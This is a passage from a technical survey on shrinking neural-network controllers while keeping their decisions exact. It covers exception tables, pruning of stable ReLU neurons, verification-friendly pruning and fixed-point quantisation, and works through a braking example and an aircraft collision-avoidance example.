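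One test dataset, a map of the crop type at each latitude and longitude, resembles a controller on a two-dimensional grid. The map takes 15.4 GB uncompressed and 341 MB with LZMA, a standard compression program. The network and its auxiliary table take 99 MB, even though the network alone is wrong at about 19% of the points. The saving depends on how regular the data is. The method compressed an artificial dataset with strong patterns to 13 MB, compared with 560 MB for LZMA, but it compressed another with weak patterns to 563 MB, compared with 815 MB for LZMA.

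An error rate of 19% would be too high for the aircraft grid. A network with that error rate can still save memory in a database, partly because the original rows contain their keys, such as the coordinates on the crop map, while a packed controller table needs no keys because a formula gives each position. Zhou and colleagues also compress the auxiliary table, which reduces the memory each exception needs.

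Controllers may also need something like the list of existing keys. A network returns an action for every state, including states outside the winning set, so its output alone doesn't show whether the proof still applies. One bit per grid point would record the winning set, but this takes 108 kB for a grid as large as the aircraft's, almost as much as the small network and its exceptions together. Where the winning set has a simple shape, as in the braking example, a formula or a small decision tree takes much less space.

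An exception table also makes late corrections easy. When rows change, Zhou and colleagues run the network on them and add only the ones it gets wrong to the exception table. They retrain the network only when the table grows too large. If designers find a mistake in a controller's original table, they can correct the compressed version in the same way, without creating new errors elsewhere.

### Storing the keys and bounding the lookup time

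In the aircraft example, the key takes up 20 of the 23 bits in each exception, so shortening the keys offers most of the remaining savings. One simple method divides the grid into 3,362 blocks of 256 points. An eight-bit position within the block then replaces each 20-bit key, and a two-byte pointer for each block shows where its exceptions start. For the small network, this reduces the exception table from 77 kB to 44 kB and the whole controller to 87 kB. If the errors could be anywhere on the grid, no method could store their positions in fewer than about 6.4 bits each on average.

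A controller has to answer before a deadline, so the slowest lookup matters more than the average. A binary search of a sorted list of 26,900 exceptions takes at most 15 comparisons, or nine with the blocks, which is negligible next to the small network's 10,500 multiplications. Searching the exception table first saves time at the failing states. For most states, though, the controller has to search the table without success and then run the network, so the deadline must allow for both.

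A hash table finds most keys in one or two steps, but some can take many more. The exceptions don't change after deployment, so engineers can try different hash functions until the longest search is short enough, and check the result by looking up every grid point. Hash tables also need some empty slots, and in the database experiments they were usually larger than plain arrays. They were also much slower when memory was short, largely because they took longer to load.

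The hash table must store enough of each key to distinguish the exceptions from all other grid points. Otherwise, a lookup for a point where the network is already correct could match an exception and return the wrong action.

A filter is a compact structure that can rule out a point as an exception but cannot confirm that it is one. If the controller checks the filter before searching a complete exception table, a false alarm only causes an unnecessary search. Checking the filter first speeds up the average lookup but not the slowest one.

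A filter can also replace the keys, because engineers can find all its false alarms on a finite grid in advance. They store the correct actions for the exceptions and the false alarms together in a compressed static function, which needs no keys. For the small network, a Bloom filter takes about 7.2 bits per exception if it gives a false alarm at one in 32 correct points. The actions for the exceptions and about 26,000 false alarms take another six bits per exception. The total of 13 bits is about the same as with the blocks, which are simpler and need no hashing.

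For a controller, compressing the exception table with a general-purpose program is less suitable than storing fixed-length entries, which take more memory but have a lookup time that is easy to bound. In the database system, a lookup may have to load and decompress a whole section of the auxiliary table before searching it, and accessing this table took most of the lookup time in the benchmark tests.

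### Falling back to the original aircraft table

An exception table corrects grid points only, so the controller has to round its measurements first. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, propose a hybrid design for aircraft collision avoidance that also covers the states between grid points:

1. They divide the state space into boxes with corners at neighbouring grid points of the original table.
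2. For each box, verification programs try to prove that every advisory the network can give inside the box is one that the table also gives there.
3. During flight, a checking module finds the box that contains the current state. If the network passed in that box, the controller uses the network. Otherwise, it uses a stored extract of the original table.

The team first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that can prove the property but not disprove it, for about 15 minutes. Slower verifiers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the remaining boxes, depending on the network. The difficult boxes were mainly in areas where the system orders the aircraft to turn.

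To keep the work manageable, the team fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft usually get similar advisories. The proof covers only these speeds, so a complete system would need many more boxes or a proof that other speeds are no worse.

The size of the fallback table depends heavily on the choice of network. For the networks Katz and colleagues analysed earlier, the list of failed boxes took 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that means about 13% of boxes failed. Damour and colleagues trained their own networks to match the original table as closely as possible, deliberately letting them overfit. The lists for these networks took about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes.

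These figures include only the coordinates of two opposite corners of each box, so the advisories in the fallback table need additional memory. Storing a 19-bit number for each box instead of its 192 bits of coordinates would reduce the larger list to under 100 kB.

In slides, Pagetti (2023) describes the same type of fallback and reports that the networks reduce memory use from 4 GB to 3 MB. The 4 GB table contains scores, so this comparison also does not measure how much memory the networks would save relative to a packed table of advisories.

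The hybrid design's guarantee is weaker than action equality. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so a network that passes there must give the same one. In the other boxes, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the network passes if it gives any of them. It could therefore recommend "weak left" at a grid point where the table recommends "clear of conflict", as long as the table recommends "weak left" at another corner of the same box. A project that needs action equality must still run the complete controller on every grid point and store any differences as exceptions.

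## Pruning a network without changing its decisions

The network's weights and biases still take up 43 of the 87 kB in the smaller exact aircraft controller from the previous section. Pruning can reduce this, but researchers prune networks for different reasons, and most methods change some decisions.

People usually prune a network to get a smaller file with about the same accuracy. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, estimate how much of each hidden layer responds to the data and affects the output, then train a new network with layers of that size. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they cut a network from 9.97 million parameters to 1.69 million, and its accuracy fell only from 54.45% to 54.44%. The two networks may still classify many images differently, because these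 accuracies guarantee only that both are right on the same 889 of the 10,000 test images.

Lossless pruning has the stricter aim of keeping the same scores for every input the network can receive. Verification-friendly pruning aims to produce a network that a verifier can prove more about, even if some of its answers change. For a controller that must be correct on a grid, pruning has to shrink the network while keeping its answers correct at every grid point, but it need not preserve the same function.

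### Neurons that never switch

A ReLU neuron computes z = w·x + b and outputs max(0, z). For some neurons, z never changes sign, whatever valid input the network receives. Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, call these neurons stable and use them to shrink a network without changing its output:

- If z is never positive, the neuron always outputs 0, so they delete it.
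- If z is never negative, the neuron outputs z itself. They merge it into other always-on neurons in the same layer if its weights are a linear combination of theirs.
- If all the remaining neurons in a layer are always on, the whole layer is linear, and the next layer can absorb it: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

For example, suppose three always-on neurons compute v + 1, d + 2 and v + d + 5. The third output equals the sum of the other two plus 2. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies the third output by 4, it can instead add 4 to its weights for the first two outputs and 8 to its bias, which makes the third neuron unnecessary.

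The hand-written braking network has eight hidden neurons. Seven compute ReLU(v), ReLU(v−1), …, ReLU(v−6), and the eighth passes on the distance d. ReLU(v) and the distance neuron are always on, because v and d are never negative. Their weights are independent, so the merging rule above does not combine them. But the coast score only uses the difference d − v, so a single neuron, ReLU(d − v + 7), can replace both. Adding 7 keeps it on even at d = 0 and v = 7, and the output bias subtracts the 7. The network now has seven hidden neurons, six of which switch between on and off. This saves no memory, though, because both versions have 23 non-zero numbers.

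### Finding stable neurons with a solver

Stable neurons are easy to find in the first layer. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible z is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, which can't vary independently, so this sum may greatly overestimate the largest z.

The exact test uses a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every neuron, it has a switch s that is either 0 or 1, and these constraints:

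z = h − g,  0 ≤ h ≤ M·s,  0 ≤ g ≤ M′·(1 − s).

Here h is the neuron's output, g is the amount by which z falls below zero, and M and M′ are upper bounds on h and g. If s = 1, g must be 0, so the neuron outputs z; if s = 0, it outputs 0. The solver then looks for the largest and smallest values of a chosen neuron's z over all valid inputs. The neuron is always off if the maximum is at most 0, and always on if the minimum is at least 0.

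Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, ran this test separately for each neuron, which is slow. The 2021 method instead looks for unstable neurons, which are much easier to identify because this takes only one input that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off. The method runs the training data through the network and lists the neurons that stay in one state throughout. A single program then searches for an input that puts as many of them as possible into their other state. It crosses those neurons off and continues until it can prove that no valid input produces any of the missing states. The neurons left on the list are stable. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was 183 times faster at the median than the 2020 method.

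Serra and colleagues' results below are averages for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The penalty, L1 regularisation, adds to the training loss the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by the number in the first column.

| L1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.92% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000075 | 98.13% | 1.1% | 2% |
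| 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% | 31% |
| 0.0003 | 97.64% | 24% | 40% |

Nothing could be removed from networks trained without the penalty. With it, many neurons have such small incoming weights that the bias alone determines whether they are on. At a penalty that did not reduce accuracy, pruning removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from larger digit networks, and up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 networks. The amount removed also depends on other training settings. At a penalty of 0.0001, pruning removed 15% of neurons in the 2020 experiments and 3.4% in the 2021 experiments, although both used two layers of 100 neurons and reached about 98.1% accuracy.

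Removing the smallest weights is a poor substitute for this test. Serra and colleagues found harmless connections with weights so large that pruning by size would remove them only after removing about 99% of all connections. When both methods removed the same number of connections, pruning by size kept 18% of those the exact method removed, so it must have removed others without proof that they were harmless.

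The solver's running time grows quickly with depth. The solver took about 3.5 seconds for the networks in the table. With five hidden layers of 100 neurons, three of five runs at one setting exceeded the three-hour limit, and the other two took over an hour on average.

Lossless pruning is exact only for real numbers, so the pruned controller still has to pass the full check on the chip.

### Replacing the solver with the full check

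For larger networks, Serra and colleagues skipped the solver and treated a neuron as stable if it never switched between active and inactive on the training data. About 1% of these neurons did switch on the test data, so the shortcut was unsafe. For a controller on a finite grid, the same shortcut is exact if the training data contain every input the network can receive. The full check already runs the network at every grid point, so the program only has to record each neuron's smallest and largest z.

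This test also finds neurons that a solver would miss. When a solver covers all real-valued inputs, it has to keep a neuron that switches on only between grid points, such as

ReLU(ReLU(v−2) − 2·ReLU(v−2.5)),

which is positive only when the speed is between 2 and 3. On whole speeds this neuron always outputs 0. This can't happen in the first layer, because z is linear there and takes its extreme values at the corners of the grid.

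Limiting the test to the winning set can make more neurons stable, including in the first layer. The neuron ReLU(v − d − 1) is on at d = 0 and v = 7, where a crash is unavoidable, but it is off at all 200 winnable points. Splitting a table among several networks has a similar effect because each network then receives fewer inputs.

### Fewer neurons for a weaker guarantee

The methods so far preserve the network's scores, at least at the grid points. A network can shrink much more if it only has to preserve its decisions. The next table shows the fewest switching neurons that the braking controller needs for each guarantee, using one hidden layer in which these neurons take only the speed as input. The counts exclude the always-on neuron that carries the linear part. The network in the last row doesn't need that neuron or a hidden layer, because its scores are linear.

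| What must stay correct | Switching neurons | Non-zero numbers | Coast when d is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores at every real-valued speed from 0 to 7 | 6 | 23 | v + max(0, v−1) + … + max(0, v−6) |
| The scores at every grid point | 3 | 14 | v + 2max(0, v−1.5) + 2max(0, v−3.5) + 2max(0, v−5.5) |
| The target policy's action at every grid point | 2 | 11 | 1.5v − 0.5 + 3max(0, v−2.5) + 3max(0, v−5.5) |
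| Some allowed action at every winnable point | 0 | 3 | 4v |

Each switching neuron puts one bend in the threshold for coasting, so k neurons give k + 1 straight pieces. The original threshold bends at six speeds, so it needs six neurons. If the scores only have to match at the grid points, the bends can move between grid speeds, and each straight piece can pass through two neighbouring speeds. It can't pass through three, because the threshold rises by one unit more at each step than at the one before. Eight speeds therefore need four pieces, which take three neurons.

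For action equality, the threshold doesn't have to be exact. At speed 4, the car may coast from d = 10 upwards, and since d is a whole number, any threshold above 9 and up to 10 gives the same decisions. The two-neuron rule uses this slack at five of the eight speeds:

| Speed v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold v(v+1)/2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 |
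| Two-neuron rule | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 28 |

Rounding the second line up to whole numbers gives the first, so the rule decides all 256 grid points correctly.

A single neuron is not enough, because it gives only two straight pieces, so at least four neighbouring speeds from 1 to 7 would have to share one. For speeds 1 to 4, the exact thresholds are 1, 3, 6 and 10. The rule's threshold must be above 0 at speed 1 and above 9 at speed 4, so the sum of these two values is more than 9. It can be at most 3 at speed 2 and at most 6 at speed 3, so the sum of those two is at most 9. On a straight line the two sums would be equal, so no line fits all four speeds. The same contradiction arises for any other four neighbouring speeds in the range, since the exact thresholds at the outer two always add up to 2 more than those at the inner two.

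Pruning down to two neurons also reduces the margin between the scores for coasting and braking. In the original network, these scores always differ by at least ½. In the two-neuron network, with a coast score of d + ¼ minus the threshold and a brake score of 0, the smallest gap is ¼. No other weights for two switching neurons give a larger gap if the coast score still rises by 1 per unit of distance. Three straight pieces have to cover speeds 1 to 7, so at least three neighbouring speeds share a piece, and the best line through three speeds leaves a gap of ¼. An engineer who also plans to store the weights in fewer bits may therefore prefer to keep a third neuron, although the two-neuron rule converts easily to whole numbers, as the next section shows.

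The two networks can disagree between grid points. At d = 17 and v = 5.5, for example, the original brakes and the pruned one coasts. The pruned network therefore needs a rounding layer in front of it, so that it never receives a speed of 5.5. The pruned network's coast score also differs from the original's by ¼ at every grid point, so it would be unsuitable for a system that averages scores over several possible states, as the aircraft controller of Julian and colleagues does.

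On a larger network, engineers can look for such savings by trial and error. They remove a neuron, retrain the others on the whole grid and run the full check. If the check fails, they either restore the neuron or add the points the network gets wrong to the exception table. In Jia and Rinard's small aircraft network, a neuron in a middle layer accounts for 101 weights and biases, or 3,232 bits at 32 bits each. An exception takes 23 bits, so removing the neuron saves memory if it adds no more than 140 errors.

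Removing individual weights saves less space than those weights occupied, because the file must record which weights remain. One bit per weight is enough for this record, which adds about 1.3 kB for the small aircraft network. The program also needs extra code to skip the zeros.

### Pruning to make proofs easier

When there are too many inputs to enumerate, engineers need a verifier that reasons about whole regions of inputs. An exact verifier may have to consider each unstable neuron both on and off, so k unstable neurons can lead to 2^k cases. Twenty can lead to about a million, although many combinations are usually impossible. Deleting stable neurons leaves the verifier fewer calculations but the same number of cases, because it never has to consider a stable neuron both ways. In the braking example, reducing the number of unstable neurons from six to two lowers the upper limit from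 64 cases to four.

Faster verifiers avoid the splits by calculating a range that contains every possible output of each neuron. These ranges are wider than necessary, and the excess grows from layer to layer. Having fewer non-zero weights can slow this growth, so the verifier can settle more cases.

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed adding a pruning step to training so that existing verifiers could handle the networks. They tested several pruning algorithms with several verifiers, and some combinations worked for the kind of networks they studied. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, point out that this approach gives no hard guarantee that the pruned network keeps its accuracy or robustness.

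Their own method rewrites a trained network one layer at a time. For each layer, a linear program looks for new weights and biases with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make many of them exactly zero. The new values must satisfy these conditions for each of a set of validation inputs:

1. Each neuron, in this layer and all later ones, stays on if it was on and off if it was off.
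2. No output of the layer changes by more than a tolerance ε.
3. The network chooses the same class as before, if required with a minimum lead over the other classes.

In the digit experiments, the conditions came from 200 images, and another 200 were used for testing. The next table shows the share of test images for which the verifier SafeDeep could prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, never changes the network's answer. All the new networks use ε = 0.

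| Hidden layers | Verified before | Verified after | Time per image before | Time per image after | Time to rewrite the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 neurons | 78% | 87.5% | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 40 s |
| 2 of 100 | 67.5% | 86.5% | 7.6 s | 1.9 s | 101 s |
| 5 of 100 | 45% | 86% | 36 s | 13 s | 147 s |
| 5 of 200 | 7% | 73% | 180 s | 68 s | 463 s |
| 8 of 100 | 40% | 79% | 93 s | 31 s | 195 s |
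| 8 of 200 | 5.5% | 69% | 325 s | 140 s | 618 s |

These are large gains for a few minutes of computing. The paper also reports up to 76 times more verified samples, but this figure is less informative because a ratio that large is only possible when the starting number is tiny. For example, with another verifier and a larger pixel change, the verified share for the network with five layers of 100 neurons rose from 0.5% to 38%, or from one image to 76.

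Marabou, an exact verifier, also settled more questions after the change. Baninajjar and colleagues gave it 1,800 questions about the smallest network, one for each test image and each wrong digit, with up to ten minutes per question. It ran out of time on 954 questions for the original network and on 288 for the new one. On 269 questions, it found a changed image for which the original network scored the wrong digit above the right one, and proved that no such image exists for the new network. This is an improvement in robustness, but it also proves that the two networks compute different functions.

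The method guarantees the same decisions only on the validation inputs. On brain recordings used to detect epileptic seizures, average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%, so some decisions on new data changed. For a controller, engineers could use the whole grid as the validation set, and condition 3 would then guarantee that the pruned network chooses the same action as the original at every grid point. For the first layer of the small aircraft network, condition 1 alone would require about 215 million constraints (250 neurons at 860,672 points), which is probably too many to solve at once. Engineers could instead solve the program for a sample of points, check the result on the full grid, add the points that fail and repeat. The output layer is much easier because it has no switching neurons. Keeping the chosen action there takes only four constraints per point, or about 3.4 million in total.

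A smaller network is not always easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues also tested nine networks from which other researchers had removed the smallest 10% to 90% of weights. These networks were still accurate, but no easier to verify than the original. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to make networks easier to verify during training instead of afterwards in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*.

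### Training a network for later compression

In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) train a network to stay accurate and provably robust after compression. At each training step, their method, CACTUS, makes a pruned copy of the current network and calculates two losses for each version. One measures ordinary errors, and the other estimates the worst error that a small change to the input could cause. Training reduces the average of these losses over the two versions.

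To prepare a network for weight quantisation, CACTUS looks for the most harmful change to the weights within a set limit and trains against it. Xu and Singh prove that the loss after rounding is no higher than the loss under this worst change, if the rounding step is no larger than the limit. In practice the method only approximates the worst change, so the proof doesn't fully cover the trained networks.

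The next table compares CACTUS with SABR, which also trains networks for provable robustness but does not account for compression. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change to the pixels alters the classification. The images are from CIFAR-10, and each pixel may change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

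| Compression | SABR, accuracy | SABR, certified | CACTUS, accuracy | CACTUS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.38% | 35.13% | 51.97% | 34.76% |
| 70% pruned, single weights | 49.96% | 31.73% | 51.94% | 32.46% |
| 70% pruned, whole units | 46.20% | 22.38% | 50.76% | 30.41% |
| 8-bit integers | 42.18% | 1.12% | 49.38% | 28.81% |

The biggest difference is in the last row, which uses a separate CACTUS network trained for low precision. SABR loses almost all its certified accuracy there. The differences after pruning single weights are small, and the paper's figures may contain errors. One entry for SABR on the handwritten digits has a certified accuracy of 95.73% and an ordinary accuracy of 94.85%. This is impossible if both refer to the same images, because a certified image must also be classified correctly.

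CACTUS preserves an average property of the network but doesn't guarantee any individual decision. A controller trained this way would still need the full check and probably an exception table. Its certified regions would also have to be small. In the braking example with v = 4, the car must brake at d = 9 and coast at d = 10, so the certified regions around these two points can't overlap.

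## Reducing the precision of weights and activations

Jia and Rinard's small aircraft network has 10,755 weights and biases, which take 43 kB at 32 bits each. At eight bits each they would take 11 kB, and the exact controller made from this network and its exception table would shrink from 87 kB to about 55 kB, before counting any new errors. Lower precision will probably cause some, and each adds 11 bits to the exception table (eight for its position in a block and three for the action). The change saves memory as long as it adds fewer than about 23,500 errors, or 2.7% of the grid.

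Many small chips also lack floating-point hardware and emulate it slowly in software. To use only integers, engineers round the activations (the neurons' outputs) as well as the weights.

### Fixed-point numbers and scale factors

A fixed-point number is an integer with an implied scale. With k fractional bits, the integer n stands for n/2^k. With three fractional bits, for example, 20 stands for 2.5, and an eight-bit signed integer covers −16 to 15.875 in steps of 1/8. Moving one bit from the integer part to the fractional part halves the step but also the range. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) describes the choice of format as a balance between range, precision and the risk of overflow.

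The scale does not have to be a power of two. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) divides the range of a layer's weights into 2^n − 1 equal steps, where n is the number of bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and n is 8, each step is 2/255, or about 0.0078. The program stores the weight 0.3 as the integer 38, which represents 0.298.

As *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains, a shared scale lets the program add up a neuron's inputs without any fractions. If all the weights in a layer have the scale s and all its inputs have the scale t, then

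Σ (s·pᵢ)(t·qᵢ) = s·t·Σ pᵢqᵢ,

and the sum on the right contains only integers. The factor s·t is positive, so it does not affect whether a ReLU neuron is on. It does not affect which action scores highest either, provided that all the scores share it.

The sum needs more bits than the numbers that went into it. Fifty products of two eight-bit numbers can add up to 819,200, which takes 21 bits including the sign. The program therefore adds them in a wider register, usually 32 bits, then rescales the result and rounds it to eight bits for the next layer.

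### Rounding and overflow

Integer sums are the same in any order, so the full check gives the same result on a workstation as on the chip, provided both programs round and handle overflow in the same way. Engineers have several options for both rounding and overflow.

*On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2024) rounds to the nearest value, with ties rounded away from zero, so the error is at most half a step. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) uses truncation, which drops the extra bits. Truncation can produce an error of almost a full step, but it takes less computation and is the default in common circuit design tools.

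Overflow occurs when a result is too large for its format. Six-bit signed numbers, for example, run from −32 to 31. If the program calculates 20 + 20, the result can wrap around to −24 or saturate at 31. Wrapping has the advantage that the order of additions doesn't matter. With wrapping, both 20 + 20 − 20 and 20 − 20 + 20 give 20. With saturation, the first gives 11 and the second gives 20. Lohar and colleagues rely on this property, because partial sums can then overflow without harm as long as the final sum fits. If the final sum does not fit, wrapping can turn a high score into a negative one.

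### When rounding cannot change the action

Suppose the reduced network changes every score at a grid point s by at most e. The best allowed action may lose e and the best forbidden action may gain e, so the margin m(s), the lead of the first over the second, shrinks by at most 2e. The network still picks an allowed action if

e < m(s)/2.

The reduced network is correct on the whole grid if this condition holds at every grid point where some action is forbidden and if e covers every rounding step on the chip.

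To calculate e, Lohar and colleagues follow the errors from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ S × error before it + new rounding errors.

Here S is the largest sum of absolute weights of any neuron in the layer. If S is 5 in each of five later layers, an error in the first layer can grow by a factor of 5^5 = 3,125 before it reaches the scores. Offsetting this growth takes 12 more fractional bits, because each bit halves the rounding error. For a controller with three state variables, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) bounds the rounding error at 0.146 in 16-bit floating point and 0.0000174 in 32-bit. The ratio is about 8,400, or roughly 2^13, which matches one halving for each of the 32-bit format's 13 extra bits of precision.

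The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Errors in different weights partly cancel, so the real change is usually well below the bound. Scores can also move together. If two actions score 1.0 and 0.9 and rounding lowers both by 0.3, their order stays the same, although the change is six times half the margin. An error can also widen the margin by moving the scores apart. Engineers who can enumerate the grid should therefore run the reduced-precision network on every point instead of rejecting it for failing the condition.

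### The braking network in whole numbers

The two-neuron braking rule uses halves, so multiplying it by two makes every number whole. The car coasts when

2d − 3v + 1 − 3·max(0, 2v − 5) − 3·max(0, 2v − 11) ≥ 0.

At v = 4, the left side is −2 for d = 9 and 0 for d = 10, so the car correctly brakes at the first distance and coasts at the second. Doubling both sides of an inequality never changes whether it holds, so the rule is still correct at all 256 grid points. The margins don't matter because nothing is rounded.

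The nine coefficients lie between −11 and 2, so each fits in five bits and the network takes 45 bits. At 32 bits each, they would take 288 bits, more than the 256-bit table. These figures exclude the code that evaluates the rule.

The left side ranges from −56 to 63 over the grid, so it just fits in a seven-bit signed register. In a six-bit register that wraps around, 63 becomes −1. The car would then brake at 61 grid points where it should coast, all of them at least 16 units from the wall. If the final result saturates instead, all 256 decisions stay correct.

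If an engineer rounds the two breakpoints, 2.5 and 5.5, to whole numbers instead of doubling the rule, the result depends on how the program breaks ties, because each breakpoint is halfway between two whole numbers.

| How the program rounds halves | Breakpoints | Coasts where it must brake | Brakes where it should coast | Bits to list the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from zero | 3 and 6 | 11 points | none | 88 |
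| To the nearest even number | 2 and 6 | none | 4 points | 32 |
| Toward zero | 2 and 5 | none | 10 points | 80 |

If the program rounds halves away from zero, the car crashes from 78 of the 200 winnable states. These are the 11 points where it wrongly coasts and 67 others that lead to one of them. With the other two options it never crashes from a winnable state, so a project that needs only allowed-action correctness could use either without an exception table. For action equality, all three are worse than doubling the rule. Rounding the breakpoints brings every coefficient down to four bits and saves nine bits in total, but the exceptions add at least 32.

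The first row also shows that the margin condition can fail at points where the action is still correct. Rounding the breakpoints up raises the coast score by 1.5 at speeds 3 to 5 and by 3 at speeds 6 and 7. The brake score is always 0, so the coast score can safely change by less than the full margin. It changes by more than that at 21 winnable points, but only 11 of them get the wrong action. At the other 10, the coast score was already higher than the brake score, so raising it doesn't change the action.

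Rounding an existing network is not the only way to get one with short numbers. Engineers can also search directly for whole-number weights that pass the full check. For the braking example, such a search can find

2d − 5v + 4 − 4·max(0, v − 3) − 4·max(0, v − 5) ≥ 0,

which is also correct at all 256 grid points. Its coefficients fit in four bits each, so it takes 36 bits. It bends at speeds 3 and 5, and no rounding of 2.5 and 5.5 together with the old slopes would have led to it.

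### Tools that prove an error bound

On grids that are too large to enumerate, engineers need a proof that the rounding errors stay small. Lohar and colleagues wrote a tool, Aster, that chooses the precision and provides such a proof. The user supplies a network, a range for each input and an error bound ε. If Aster finds a solution, every output of the fixed-point program is within ε of the output in exact arithmetic, for every input in the ranges. It works in three steps:

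1. It calculates a range for every intermediate result and reserves enough integer bits to hold it.
2. It solves a mixed-integer linear program that looks for the cheapest numbers of fractional bits that keep the total error below ε and prevent overflow.
3. It chooses the precision of the weights and partial sums, so that each neuron's sum is accurate to the last bit it keeps. A sum of p products needs about log2(p) + 1 extra fractional bits along the way.

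The solver itself uses finite precision, which can undermine the proof. Lohar and colleagues rejected two widely used commercial solvers because their tolerance of one millionth was too coarse for the rounding errors involved.

One test network, with 500 hidden neurons, steers a simple model of a car. The error bound was 0.001. Aster took less than 50 seconds and assigned between 18 and 34 bits to different numbers. Daisy, an earlier tool for general programs, took more than 2.7 hours. On an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, Aster's program needed 27 clock cycles, compared with 178 for Daisy's.

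Aster found a solution for 15 of 18 test controllers at an error bound of 0.001, with inputs stored to 32 fractional bits. The other three failed because the calculated ranges of intermediate results grew to around a billion. For one of these, an aircraft controller, narrowing the range of a single input from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] was enough for Aster to find a solution. Splitting the input range into parts and treating each separately may therefore help when Aster fails.

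Aster targets controllers that output a continuous value, such as an acceleration. Its bound could also keep a choice between actions unchanged if ε is below half the smallest margin on the grid. But the formats it finds use 18 to 34 bits per number, which saves little compared with 32-bit floating point. The braking network needs only four or five bits because enumeration tests the actual decisions, while Aster must allow for the worst combination of errors at every real-valued input.

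Popinns also generates fixed-point programs with a bounded error. It relies on dynamic analysis, which observes the network as it runs, according to *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025). The observed ranges normally cover only the inputs in the test runs, but running every point of a finite grid would make them exact.

### From an error bound to a safe system

An error bound is useful only if the system is safe with errors of that size. *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) presents Nexus, a tool that combines this safety check with program generation. Nexus first calculates all the states the system can reach within a fixed time, adding an error of up to ε to the network's output at every step. If none of these states is unsafe, Nexus passes their ranges and the same ε to Aster, which generates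 the program.

In one example, a controller balances a pendulum on a cart. With ε = 0.00001, Nexus proved that all four state variables stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second, or 20 control steps, but the proof does not cover later steps.

| Error bound ε | Fractional bits of the inputs | Controllers proved safe, of 12 | Programs generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.00001 | 32 | 8 | 7 |

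The smaller error bound is harder to meet, but it led to two more programs. One is for MountainCar, which Nexus could prove safe only with the smaller error. The other is for a cruise controller that Nexus proved safe in both settings. It needed the finer inputs of the second setting because, with only 20 fractional bits, the input error grew too much through the network. A larger cruise controller failed in both settings, although Nexus had proved it safe with either error size.

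Teuber and colleagues prove safety for an unlimited time. They start from a control rule that a person has already proved safe, then show that the network satisfies the rule even when errors disturb it. They found that some safe rules leave no room for error. In their example, a robot at distance p from a wall drives toward it and picks a speed v for the next T seconds. It is safe as long as Tv ≤ p. But if the robot can only drive forward, the only safe speed at the wall is exactly 0, and the smallest rounding error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still push the robot forward step by step, and neither does more precision. If the robot can also reverse, it can correct for errors of up to half its top speed.

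After this change, the team proved one controller for the robot safe with errors of up to 0.25 in the measured distance and the speed. A program that uses 32 bits for every number has an error of about 0.000005, so it is far more accurate than necessary. Daisy found a version that uses at most 17 bits and takes 30 clock cycles instead of 68.

The same problem came up in a case study. An existing rule for cruise control counted a state as safe even if full braking would only just avoid a crash, which assumes that the car brakes at exactly full force. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the rule before they could prove anything about the network. They then applied the method to four networks.

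| Network | Output | Verification time, exact arithmetic | Verification time, with errors | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Acceleration | 2 min | 9.3 min | 31–32 |
| Cruise control | One of three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 29–32 |
| Aircraft, last advisory "do not climb" | Advisory | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | up to 42 |
| Aircraft, last advisory "do not descend" | Advisory | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | up to 42 |

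Allowing for errors made verification at most five times slower. Choosing the precision took another one and a half to two hours per network. The resulting programs are safe, but they use only 2% to 6% fewer bits than they would in the shortest format that gives every number the same length.

For the three networks that choose an action, the proof guarantees closed-loop safety, but not that rounding leaves every action unchanged. Near a boundary between two actions, any rounding error can swap them for some real-valued inputs, so no finite precision preserves every decision. The proof therefore shows that the system stays safe whichever of the two actions the network picks there. On a grid, rounding can still preserve every action, because there may be no grid point close enough to the boundary for a swap.

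### Searching for the fewest bits

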